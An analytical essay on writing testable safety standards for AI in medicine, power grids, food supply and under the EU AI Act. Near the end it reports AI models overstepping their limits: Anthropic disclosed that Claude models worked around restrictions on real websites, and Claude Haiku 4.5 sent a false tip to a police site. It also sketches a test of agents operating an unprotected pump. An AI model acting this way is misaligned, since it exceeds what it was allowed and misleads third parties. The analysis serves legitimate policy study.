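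Many Class II devices reach the market because the FDA finds them "substantially equivalent" to an older product. This requirement is also comparative, but it compares devices rather than patients' outcomes. For UpDoc, the older product was an insulin app called d-Nav. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies of UpDoc as "not applicable" and relies on software testing and studies of whether people could use the app safely. That evidence is reasonable for an algorithm that follows a doctor's instructions, but it would be poor for a system that created its own treatment plan.

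Makers normally need a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety, but the FDA can approve some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The changes allowed under UpDoc's plan include new languages, new ways to enter data and support for mealtime doses. The updated software must pass every test, and the dosing logic must stay deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. The maker can also update the highest dose that a clinician can set, so this built-in limit can change without a new clearance. The clinician's own maximum still protects each patient.

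Some software that advises doctors is exempt. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendation, so that they do not mainly rely on the software.

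Before January 2026, the FDA read the third condition as requiring a list of options. It now also chooses not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, gives examples of where the line falls:

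| FDA does not enforce device rules | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself |
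| Suggests care for long-term back pain | Suggests care for back pain after a serious injury |

The line makes sense in urgent cases, when a doctor has no time to check the software's reasoning, but it is less convincing as protection against omissions. A doctor can review the reasons shown for a recommended antibiotic, but the screen shows none for a test the software never mentioned. The FDA recognises this danger, since the briefing says that people who rely too much on software may fail to act because nothing prompted them. Even so, a chatbot that only reads text and advises doctors could meet all four conditions.

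The exemption does not cover software for patients. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance leaves open how the FDA will treat patient chatbots, symptom checkers and AI-generated prescription renewals. People may also ask a general-purpose chatbot for medical advice even if its maker never intended that use, which is a problem for the FDA and for the EU's test of intended purpose.

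### Should an AI system have to match the median doctor?

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on ideas for regulating devices that use generative AI. The agency stresses that its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and does not propose any change in policy. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that, under the paper's approach, risk would depend on how independently a system acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. The paper also suggests assessing AI somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, with standard tests, then checks in realistic settings, then monitoring in use.

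According to Innolitics, the paper suggests comparing open-ended answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". A system would fail the tests if it missed an emergency, but also if it sent everyone to the emergency department. This is much closer to a usable requirement than "don't kill the patients", because it names an alternative to compare the system with and penalises both kinds of error.

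Lenz criticises the FDA's discussion paper for not explaining how makers should derive the pass marks for their tests. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how those levels correspond to device Classes I to III.

The comparison with doctors has limits too. Medical schools can test a student on a sample of cases because someone who handles those well can usually handle similar ones. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this is less true of language models, which did worse when irrelevant details changed. A model's mistakes can also recur in every hospital that uses it.

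The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, supports this because a pre-launch study tests only one version and can bankrupt a small company. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. By early November, the agency had received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

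Monitoring would work better for some harms than for others. A patient who has a bad reaction to a drug may report it, but one who never heard about an urgent scan has no reason to complain. Independent clinicians would therefore need to check samples of conversations for omissions, which is one of the FDA's suggestions. By the rule of three, they would have to review about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing an omission that happened once in 10,000.

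## Can limits on single systems protect the power and food supply?

Grid engineers already have numerical definitions of failure, and these apply whether a person, a fixed program or an AI system makes the decisions.

*Frequency* is the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second, normally 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. All the generators on a grid turn in step. If customers draw more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and if customers draw less, it rises. Continental European rules treat a deviation of 0.05 Hz as ordinary and set 0.8 Hz as the largest deviation that should occur, even for a moment. *Voltage* varies from place to place, so operators keep each part of the grid within its own band. On most of Europe's 400-kilovolt (kV) lines, the band runs from 360 to 420 kV.

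The *N-1 criterion* requires the grid to keep working after the sudden loss of any one component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Planners also set targets for how often generation may fall short of demand. Britain aims for an average of no more than three hours of shortage a year, and many US grids aim for no more than one day with a shortage in ten years. These targets exclude damage to local lines, which causes most of the power cuts that customers notice.

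An AI system that ran a grid would be subject to all these limits. For example, North American rules give an operator 30 minutes to correct a large imbalance between supply and demand, whatever software it uses. This supports the op-ed's claim that quality controls are ready-made. However, most of these limits apply to the whole grid, and an engineer still has to work out what they require of a single controller or power station.

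### Cutting off some customers to save the rest

Suppose a European grid is supplying 30 gigawatts (GW) when plants producing 3 GW suddenly stop. Until reserves respond, the frequency falls each second by

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power and S is the capacity of the generators still running. H is how many seconds those generators could supply their full output using only the energy in their spinning parts. If H is 4 seconds and S is 30 GW, the frequency falls by about 0.6 Hz a second. It reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds and 47.5 Hz in 4 seconds. At around 47.5 Hz, power stations start to disconnect to protect their turbines, which makes the shortage worse.

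No operator can react that fast, so relays cut off blocks of customers as the frequency falls, which engineers call *automatic load shedding*. In continental Europe, it must start at 49 Hz with at least 5% of demand and reach about 45% by 48 Hz. In the example, cutting off 3 GW would restore the balance. If it took an hour to reconnect those customers, they would go without 3 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A ten-hour blackout of the whole grid would leave customers without 300 gigawatt-hours.

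A controller that obeyed a ban on cutting off power, with no exception for load shedding, could lose the whole grid to avoid disconnecting a tenth of it. A better rule would require the controller to disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls to set levels, forbid it to disconnect anyone for other reasons, and limit how long any one household goes without power. During a freeze in February 2021, Texas operators cut off up to 20 GW by hand and prevented a collapse that was minutes away. But some homes stayed without power for days because the operators could not rotate the cuts. The state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm, about two-thirds of them to exposure to cold.

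### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all their power. The official investigation came from a 49-member panel of grid operators and regulators, which ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives this sequence, in local time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Wind and solar plants producing 355 megawatts (MW) disconnect in Granada |
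| 12:33:16 | Solar plants producing 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants producing 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of continental Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

The blackout began with high voltage, not a shortage of power. Voltage depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines tend to raise it. When a plant that was absorbing reactive power disconnected, the voltage rose and caused other plants to disconnect.

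Several earlier events had left the grid vulnerable. That morning, power flows between Spain and the rest of Europe had begun to oscillate. Operators followed an agreed procedure that stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range. They had also disconnected some of the *shunt reactors*, which absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the oscillations. Staff had to reconnect these by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage rose. Some conventional plants absorbed less than expected under the rules and faced no financial penalty for this.

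The permitted range also left little room for error. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. According to EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, most Spanish wind and solar plants on that grid disconnect after about a second at 444 kV (1.11 times the normal voltage), only 9 kV above Spain's limit. Some equipment disconnected at lower grid voltages. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the first loss came when overvoltage protection tripped on the lower-voltage side of a transformer, while the 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV and still within its limit.

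Load shedding started automatically in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It corrects a shortage of power, but the voltage on this grid was too high, and disconnecting customers leaves the lines more lightly loaded. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, and restoring the grid took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

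Spain's grid operator, REE, argued that so many factors combined that the incident went beyond the N-1 criterion, which protects against one failure at a time. ENTSO-E's panel also found no single cause, and it did not assign liability. But a grid that meets the criterion should survive losing a nuclear reactor, and the first loss, of 355 MW, was much smaller than a reactor's output. The criterion offers much less protection when one plant's disconnection makes the next plant's more likely.

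ENTSO-E's list of causes does not include AI, but the same thing could happen with AI controllers. High voltage can destroy a transformer, so each owner had a good reason to disconnect early, as trading firms did when they paused their programs during the flash crash. A standard that only required each plant to avoid damage would encourage early disconnection. The grid also needs a *ride-through* requirement, which specifies the voltages and frequencies at which equipment must stay connected, and for how long. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings violated existing requirements or did not suit the grid's needs.

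Germany discovered a similar flaw in its solar panels, most of which had to disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz. On a sunny day, a slight rise in frequency could have disconnected several gigawatts at once. From 2012, the government had grid companies refit hundreds of thousands of installations, many of them with different thresholds. The five very different trading models in the market example apply the same remedy, but a grid operator can check a panel's threshold much more easily than a regulator can compare those models.

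### Data centres that disconnect together

AI already affects the grid through its demand for electricity. On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia suddenly stopped drawing about 3,800 MW from the grid and switched to their own generators. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., had never seen a larger transfer of this kind. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of PJM and the local utility, Dominion.

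A conductor on a 230 kV line came loose, apparently because its bolts had not been tightened properly. The grid's protection worked as it should, isolating the fault within three cycles, or a twentieth of a second, at each attempt to reconnect the line. But the data centres' own protection reacted to the disturbance, and 2,970 MW of demand dropped off the grid. The voltage then rose, and another 1,099 MW dropped off about a minute later. (These figures add up to slightly more than the total, which is an estimate.) The frequency reached 60.092 Hz, and PJM corrected the imbalance in nine minutes, well within the 30 allowed.

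Nobody else lost power, but the event resembled the start of the Iberian blackout, except that customers disconnected rather than power stations. PJM quotes Emanuel Bernabeu, the chairman of its operating committee, as saying of the data centres that "we feel they are disconnecting too early". Two similar events, in July 2024 and February 2025, had each removed about 1,500 MW of demand. Savalia (2026) explains in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that customers' own protection systems accounted for all of the loss in the first event.

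A standard based on a data centre's function would probably miss this hazard. The centre's function is computing, so the standard might cover wrong answers or stolen data, but the danger to the grid came from the settings on the centre's own power supply. The op-ed's rule against crashing the power supply covers the hazard because it starts from the outcome. An analyst then has to ask everyone connected to the grid how they might contribute to a crash, including those whose job has nothing to do with electricity.

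Regulators have begun to write limits. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards, issued an alert titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies, including studying which faults might make data centres disconnect together. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that data centres can drop off the grid, or make its power oscillate, within seconds. The alert was only NERC's third at this level, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). But it is not mandatory, and companies that ignore it face no penalty.

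In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission decided that voluntary timelines were not enough and gave NERC until 31 December to file the first mandatory standards for computational loads (FERC, 2026, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*). The drafts covered sites that draw at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM both sent proposals to the commission in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

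Wharton explained in August that NERC's first standards would not specify which disturbances a data centre must ride through. NERC expected to add that requirement in 2027. PJM has therefore proposed its own ride-through requirements for sites of 50 MW or more, to start on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to show compliance before connecting, and existing ones would have a year. PJM (2026) says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if the data centres had followed them. PJM already serves about 10 GW of these loads and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030.

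These rules could be easy to test. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) discusses a proposed rule that would require a data centre to restore 90% of its demand within 500 milliseconds. An engineer can check that with a recorder and a clock, without knowing which AI models run inside or how they work.

### AI in grid operation

AI also helps people run the grid, mostly by forecasting demand, wind and sunshine. Britain's grid operator has used machine learning to predict solar output over the next few hours from satellite images. In 2025, California's grid operator began testing a generative AI tool that reads reports of equipment outages, which engineers had previously searched by hand. Some systems also act, such as Tesla's Autobidder software, which buys and sells electricity for the operators of large batteries and controls when the batteries charge and discharge.

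NERC requires certified human operators in the control rooms that run the grid, but does not generally restrict the software that may advise them. The CISA guidance recommends limiting AI's active control. Keeping a person in charge is sensible for decisions that take minutes, such as starting a power station. A person would be far too slow for load shedding, which grid companies already leave to simple relays.

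A system that only gives advice can also cause a shortage. If a model forecasts 5 GW more solar power than the panels produce, and the operator has 2 GW in reserve, the grid is 3 GW short. The standard for a forecasting system therefore needs a limit on its errors, and the operator needs enough reserves to cover errors up to that limit. The limit should focus on the worst errors, because a model with a lower average error could still miss a storm.

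A limit on single devices can sometimes prevent a shared failure. Suppose a million electric cars in Britain wait for cheap electricity and all start charging at midnight, at 7 kilowatts each. Demand would jump by 7 GW, nearly four times the largest sudden loss of generation that the British grid plans for. Since 2022, British rules have required new home chargers to wait for a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before responding to a price change. If each charger picks its own delay, demand rises by only about 12 MW a second.

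The rule works with any charging software, and a tester can check it on one charger. But nobody could have worked it out by studying one charger, which draws about as much power as an electric shower. The regulator had to consider the whole grid first, then decide what each device should do.

### How a dairy turns a prohibition into a limit

The food industry's Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) system is the closest model of a quality control derived from a prohibition. The American food company Pillsbury developed it with NASA and the US Army in the 1960s, when the prohibition was, in effect, that food must not poison the astronauts. Testing the finished meals was impractical because each test destroyed a meal. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one meal in 1,000 was contaminated would have taken 3,000 clean tests. Pillsbury instead identified the production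 steps where contamination could occur and controlled those.

A *critical control point* is a step at which control is essential to prevent a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. At a dairy, pasteurisation is the obvious one:

| Part of the plan | What it means for milk |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Live bacteria in raw milk, such as *Salmonella* and *Listeria* |
| Critical limit | At least 72°C for at least 15 seconds |
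| Monitoring | A sensor continuously measures the temperature of the heated milk |
| Corrective action | A valve sends milk that is too cool back for reheating, and staff find the cause |
| Record | A chart shows the temperature and the valve's position, and staff keep it for inspectors |

The limit comes from experiments on heat-resistant bacteria. Under international guidelines, pasteurisation should kill at least 99.999% of *Coxiella burnetii*, which causes Q fever and survives heat better than most other dangerous bacteria in milk. As with chlorine, the rule allows a small number of survivors.

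A dairy enforces the 15 seconds with a *holding tube*, a pipe long enough to keep the heated milk hot for that time. At 10,000 litres an hour, about 42 litres pass in 15 seconds, which would fill 21 metres of pipe with an inside diameter of 5 centimetres. The tube has to be somewhat longer because milk in the middle flows faster than milk near the wall. An inspector can check the tube by injecting salty water at one end and timing its arrival at the other.

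The sensor sits at the end of the tube, just before the valve. The valve is an interlock, like the shut-off at the waterworks, and normally returns to the reheating position if it loses power. An AI system could therefore control the heater, as long as it could not change the valve's threshold or speed up the pump.

Like other hazard analyses, a HACCP plan can miss a hazard. In 1985, milk from a dairy near Chicago caused more than 16,000 confirmed *Salmonella* infections. Investigators suspected that raw milk had got into the pasteurised milk through the plant's pipes, a fault that even perfect temperature records could not have revealed.

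### Safe food that does not arrive

A HACCP plan also sets no limit on how far supply can fall. A dairy whose valve sent back every litre for a week would comply fully, like the waterworks that supplies no water. Wallis's prohibition on crashing the food supply therefore needs a second set of limits, on supply itself, and food law contains far fewer of those.

On 5 June 2025, United Natural Foods (UNFI), a large American wholesaler and the main distributor for the supermarket chain Whole Foods, found an intruder in its computer network. It took some of its systems offline to contain the damage, which interrupted its ability to fill orders. As in Spain and Virginia, much of the disruption came from a sensible act of self-protection. Shelves emptied in some shops over the following days, although the food in UNFI's warehouses was still safe. The company later estimated that it lost $350 million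 to $400 million in sales because of the incident.

A continuity rule could require a food distributor to deliver, for example, 60% of its normal volume within 48 hours of losing its ordering software, starting with hospitals and towns that have only one grocery shop. A tester could switch the software off for a weekend and count the lorries sent out. The deadline can be much longer than on a power grid because shops and households store food. The European Union's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which covers large food producers and wholesalers, is a process rule. It requires plans for backup and recovery but does not set a minimum volume or a deadline for deliveries.

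Limits on each company would still not prevent a shortage that several companies cause together. Suppose ten supermarket chains each order 100 tonnes of flour a week from a mill that can produce 1,100. Nine of them use the same AI ordering system. After a news story about a poor harvest, the system raises their orders by 30%, which is within its limit. Orders now total 1,270 tonnes, so the mill fills 87% of each order. The nine chains receive 113 tonnes each, more than they need, while the tenth receives 87 and runs short.

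A 10% limit on increases would have prevented this, because the orders would have totalled only 1,090 tonnes. But whoever set that limit would have to know the mill's capacity and what all ten chains might order. Grid operators collect such information from power stations and large customers, and can refuse to connect a plant that does not provide it. Food suppliers usually treat it as a commercial secret, and in most countries no authority is responsible for balancing their orders.

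## Which systems does a function-based rule cover?

A limit on a grid controller or a distributor's ordering software protects people only if the law behind it covers that system. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines most of the systems it regulates by the job they do, so it is a good test of whether function can decide what a rule covers. The Act bans a few practices and permits a larger group of "high-risk" systems if they meet requirements, including ones on accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

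The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways a system can become high-risk. The first applies when the system is a safety component of a product such as a lift, a gas appliance or a medical device, or is such a product itself, and EU product law requires an outside assessment. The second applies when the system's use is on a list covering eight areas, including critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. The list is exhaustive, so a dangerous use that lawmakers left out is not high-risk under this route unless the Commission adds it.

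Wallis's six prohibitions fit this scheme unevenly:

| Harm to prevent | What the high-risk category covers |
|---|---|
| Market crash | Credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading |
| Death of a patient | Medical devices that need an outside assessment, and systems that rank emergency calls |
| Loss of power | Safety components in electricity supply |
| Loss of water | Safety components in water supply |
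| Loss of food | Nothing specific to food supply |
| Fire | Safety components of some products, such as gas appliances |

Trading algorithms have their own rules in RTS 6. Food supply has no equivalent rules, so the ordering system that nine supermarket chains shared in the flour example would not count as high-risk.

### The job the provider describes

The *provider* is the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. Classification depends on the system's *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The evidence for that purpose is what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

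A system's intended purpose is close to its function, but the two can differ. If a waterworks lets an office chatbot set the chlorine dose, the chatbot's function there is dosing chlorine, while its intended purpose may still be writing e-mails. Lawmakers had a practical reason to rely on intended purpose, since a provider has to classify its system before selling it, when there may be no customers to observe.

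A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person must approve its decisions. The European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status, since oversight does not change the system's purpose.

### Safety components in water and power

For infrastructure, the list covers only *safety components*. The Act defines these as components that either fulfil a safety function or endanger people's health and safety or property if they fail or malfunction.

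The draft guidelines set three conditions for infrastructure, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald summarises them in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. A system must meet all three:

- Its provider intends it to be a safety component.
- It helps to manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- Its user is an organisation that a national government has designated as a critical entity under a separate EU directive.

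Because of the last condition, the same controller could be high-risk in a city's waterworks but not in a small town's. A supplier may also not know which rules apply, because a critical entity does not have to disclose its status. The Commission replies that suppliers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that buyers can require this in contracts.

The draft then narrows the meaning of "safety component". The system has to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly, through one of six safety functions. The examples here are hypothetical ones for a waterworks:

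| Safety function | Example |
|---|---|
| Detect a dangerous situation | Notice a pressure surge that could burst a main |
| Detect a need for maintenance | Notice that a high-pressure valve is wearing out |
| Prevent harm | Block a pump from starting while its readings are abnormal |
| Control or limit harm | Lower the pressure in a cracked main |
| Reduce the consequences | Shut off a main that has burst |
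| Control or supervise another safety system | Check in real time that the automatic shut-off is working |

The chlorine controller is probably high-risk, but a supplier could reasonably argue that it is not, because chlorine protects the people who drink the water rather than the pipes. The controller's purpose is to keep people from falling ill, and its failure could poison them, so it seems to pass both tests in the Act's definition. The Commission also counts a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water.

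That argument would be stronger if the works had an independent shut-off, because the Commission wants assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. Like the Machinery Regulation, this approach gives companies a reason to keep the safety device separate. But assessors need to check each hazard, because the interlock described earlier closes the valve when the water has too little chlorine and does nothing when it has too much.

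### Similar systems, different answers

The Commission illustrates the boundary with examples:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Analyses traffic flow but does not trigger changes |
| Data centres | Controls the fire alarm | Predicts the load on the network |
| Water and gas | Senses pressure in a water system | Predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance, while separate safety systems keep working |
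| Electricity | Detects anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Detects anomalies and warns the control room of a likely outage |

The distinction for roads is clear enough, because one system changes the lights and the other only provides information. The electricity examples are much harder to tell apart, because both systems look for anomalies and leave the decision to someone else. The Commission excludes the outage warning partly because it does not act by itself, but the high-risk system does not necessarily do so either.

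Other examples are hard to reconcile with the draft's rules. Detecting a need for maintenance is one of the six safety functions, yet the draft places both of its example predictive maintenance tools outside the category. It also excludes components that only prevent damage by third parties, but includes cameras and radar that guard the perimeter of an electricity site, presumably against intruders. A grid company could therefore use the examples to argue either that a new anomaly detector is covered or that it isn't.

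These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance software company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission's help page *Critical Infrastructure* still referred to draft guidelines in September, and the final version had apparently not appeared by early December.

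### Can a system cause a blackout and still fall outside?

The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that forecasts grid imbalances, perhaps for the next 15 minutes, under human supervision. It accepts that a malfunction could mislead grid staff and traders, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. It still classifies the system as not high-risk, because it sees no direct link between the system and the harm.

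This is a serious gap for anyone who wants a rule against crashing the power supply, since a bad enough forecast can cause a shortage, as the solar example showed. The lawmakers also had such disruption in mind, as *Recital 55*, in the Act's introductory text, justifies the category partly by the risk of "appreciable disruptions in the ordinary conduct of social and economic activities".

The draft's focus on physical integrity can lead it to cover the wrong systems. Software that disconnects a power plant early, as happened in the Iberian blackout, would probably be a safety component because it protects the plant, while software that keeps the voltage steady for customers might count only as optimisation.

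The European Commission interprets the same definition more broadly for ordinary products. It would treat an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently as a safety component if the system's failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire, even though the system's purpose is to save energy. A forecaster for a national grid does not qualify on the basis of the damage its failure might do.

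The Commission favors the narrow reading mainly because the AI Act is based on product safety law, so it thinks classification should depend mostly on what the system itself protects. It also wants to avoid burdening most AI systems in the listed areas. A defender of this reading could add that nearly all of a power company's software might contribute to an outage. If a remote contribution were enough, inspectors would have to divide their time between automatic shut-offs and software that checks photographs of newly installed meters. Reserves and the N-1 criterion should also keep a single bad forecast from blacking out a grid.

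This defence is good for a forecast that a person reads, but weaker for an optimiser that sends commands. In Britain, if software wrongly switched 1 gigawatt (GW) of batteries from full discharge to full charge, the grid would lose 2 GW within moments. That is slightly more than the largest sudden loss the grid's operator plans for, and it would happen with every battery working normally.

A better boundary would use the failure test that the Act already contains. An assessor would assume the system produces its worst possible output, then check whether something independent, such as a relay or a reserve, would prevent the harm. If nothing would, the system is a safety component. The forecaster would not be a safety component as long as the operator's reserves covered its worst error, but the battery software probably would be. This test takes more work than reading the provider's description,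 because the assessor has to understand the grid.

### What lawmakers changed in 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers believed the old definition of a safety component risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the new definition, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. A system that serves only to assist users, optimise performance or make a service more efficient does not fulfil a safety function.

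However, the lawmakers kept the failure test. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that a system still qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The battery optimiser might therefore qualify under this test, even though it would not meet the purpose test. The Commission's draft guidelines, published before this amendment, require infrastructure systems to perform one of the six safety functions. If the final guidelines keep that requirement, they will be hard to reconcile with the Act's text.

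The amendment also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards were not ready:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Machinery now falls mainly under the Machinery Regulation instead.

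A system already on the market before its compliance date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The law firm Cooley explains that the exemption covers a whole model, so a company can keep selling new units of an old design. For example, a private waterworks could buy an AI controller in 2029 that meets none of the high-risk requirements if the supplier sold the first unit of that model in November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

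The exemption suits a lift better than an AI system, which its maker may retrain every few months. Someone will have to decide when retraining counts as a significant change in design. Too high a threshold could let the exemption last for decades, but too low a threshold might lead a supplier to delay a safety fix to keep its exemption.

### A prohibition that works for general-purpose models

The July amendment also added a ban that does not depend on intended purpose alone. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. This is the last of the nine banned practices listed on the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*.

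"Nudifier" apps are the easy case, because producing such images is their purpose. A general-purpose image generator has no such purpose but may produce the same images on request. The lawmakers did not want to ban every system with the technical ability, so they made the ban on selling such a system depend on conditions. According to Cooley, the provider of a system that is not intended for this breaks the rule if:

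- the prohibited material is a reasonably foreseeable outcome of the system's design, training or features
- the outcome is reproducible without significant technical modification
- the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report

The maker of a photo editor that changes people's clothes can foresee the misuse, but the maker of a chess program cannot. Reproducibility helps distinguish a chance result from a reliable method. If a tester gets a prohibited image once in 100,000 attempts and can never get it again, that is weak evidence against the provider, whereas a wording that works nine times out of ten is clearly reproducible.

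The European Union considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. Possible measures include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A provider cannot excuse a weak filter by showing that its competitors' filters are just as weak, because safeguards must also be effective. When a competitor develops a much better filter, the standard rises without a new law.

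*Deployers*, the organisations that use a system, face a narrower ban. They break it only if they use the system for the purpose of producing the prohibited material. A design studio that gets such an image by accident has not broken the rule, even if the provider has. Having separate bans for providers and deployers makes clear who is responsible, which "don't kill the patients" leaves open.

The amendment also defines the forbidden result in detail. It specifies which body parts count as intimate and excludes cartoonish depictions and images the person has consented to. It allows brightening an existing intimate photograph but not making it more revealing.

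The amendment does not set a number for "sufficiently reduce". Suppose an image service receives 10 million requests a day, one in 1,000 asks for something prohibited, and the safeguards miss one in 1,000 of those. The service would produce ten prohibited images a day. A regulator could reasonably call this a good filter or an unacceptable one. The duty to correct reported misuse helps, since each report can reveal a wording that the provider then blocks. It helps less with a model that anyone can download, because the provider cannot update every copy. The amendment therefore requires only corrections that are reasonable for the way the provider released the system.

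The rule is workable partly because the harm is visible in the output. An inspector can see whether an image is realistic and intimate, but not whether the person shown consented. A provider can avoid that problem by refusing to generate any realistic intimate image of someone who might be real, though this also blocks some lawful images.

Lawmakers could use similar wording for the op-ed's sectors. For example, they could forbid a company from selling an AI agent if operating industrial equipment without permission is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the company lacks adequate safeguards. A tester could give the agent an ordinary office task on a simulated network that includes an unprotected control panel for a pump, then count how often the agent operates the pump. Judging commands would be harder than judging images. "Close valve 12" could be correct in one plant and disastrous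 in another, so the tester would need a record of what the agent had permission to do.

### When the model has no fixed function

The Commission's draft classifies general-purpose systems mainly by how their providers describe them. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything, the system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. The provider can avoid this by excluding those uses, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that the exclusion must be express and consistent. Excluding credit scoring in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertisements show a bank using the system to score loan applicants.

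Many providers will probably exclude high-risk uses. If a waterworks then adapts a chatbot with such an exclusion to dose chlorine, it may have changed the chatbot's intended purpose, and the European Commission explains that it can then take on the provider's duties. This is partly fair, because the waterworks chose the use. But it knows far less about the model than the company that trained it, and a tendency that arose in training is hard for a customer to detect, as Ball and Ramakrishnan objected.

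The Commission treats several linked components as one system if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose, which stops a provider from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. However, this does not help if an AI agent does something nobody intended.

Anthropic described such actions on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and the company's own work, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, reported in the October 2026 Fortune article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam,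 but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic considered the impact minimal, and one false tip among the spam is a small harm. But a standard for the model's assigned task would probably not have prevented it. If the task was to test a website or collect information, the standard would have covered mistakes in that work, and the people writing it would have had little reason to think of murder investigations. The same model could do much more damage with access to a utility's control page. As with the data centres in Virginia, Wallis's prohibitions would cover that damage, but a standard derived from the system's function would not.

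### Restrict the deployment, or regulate the developer too?

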